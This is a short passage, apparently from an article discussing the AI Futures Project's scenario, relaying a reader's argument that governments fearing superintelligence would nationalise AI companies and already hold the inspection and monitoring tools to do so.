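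Voters might also want their governments to go further than the plan does. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why no government in the scenario takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that politicians who believed superintelligence was coming and could be as dangerous as a weapon would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and that "take them over" is an easy election promise. A government that took over the companies would already have the inspectors, the taps and a list of every large data centre.
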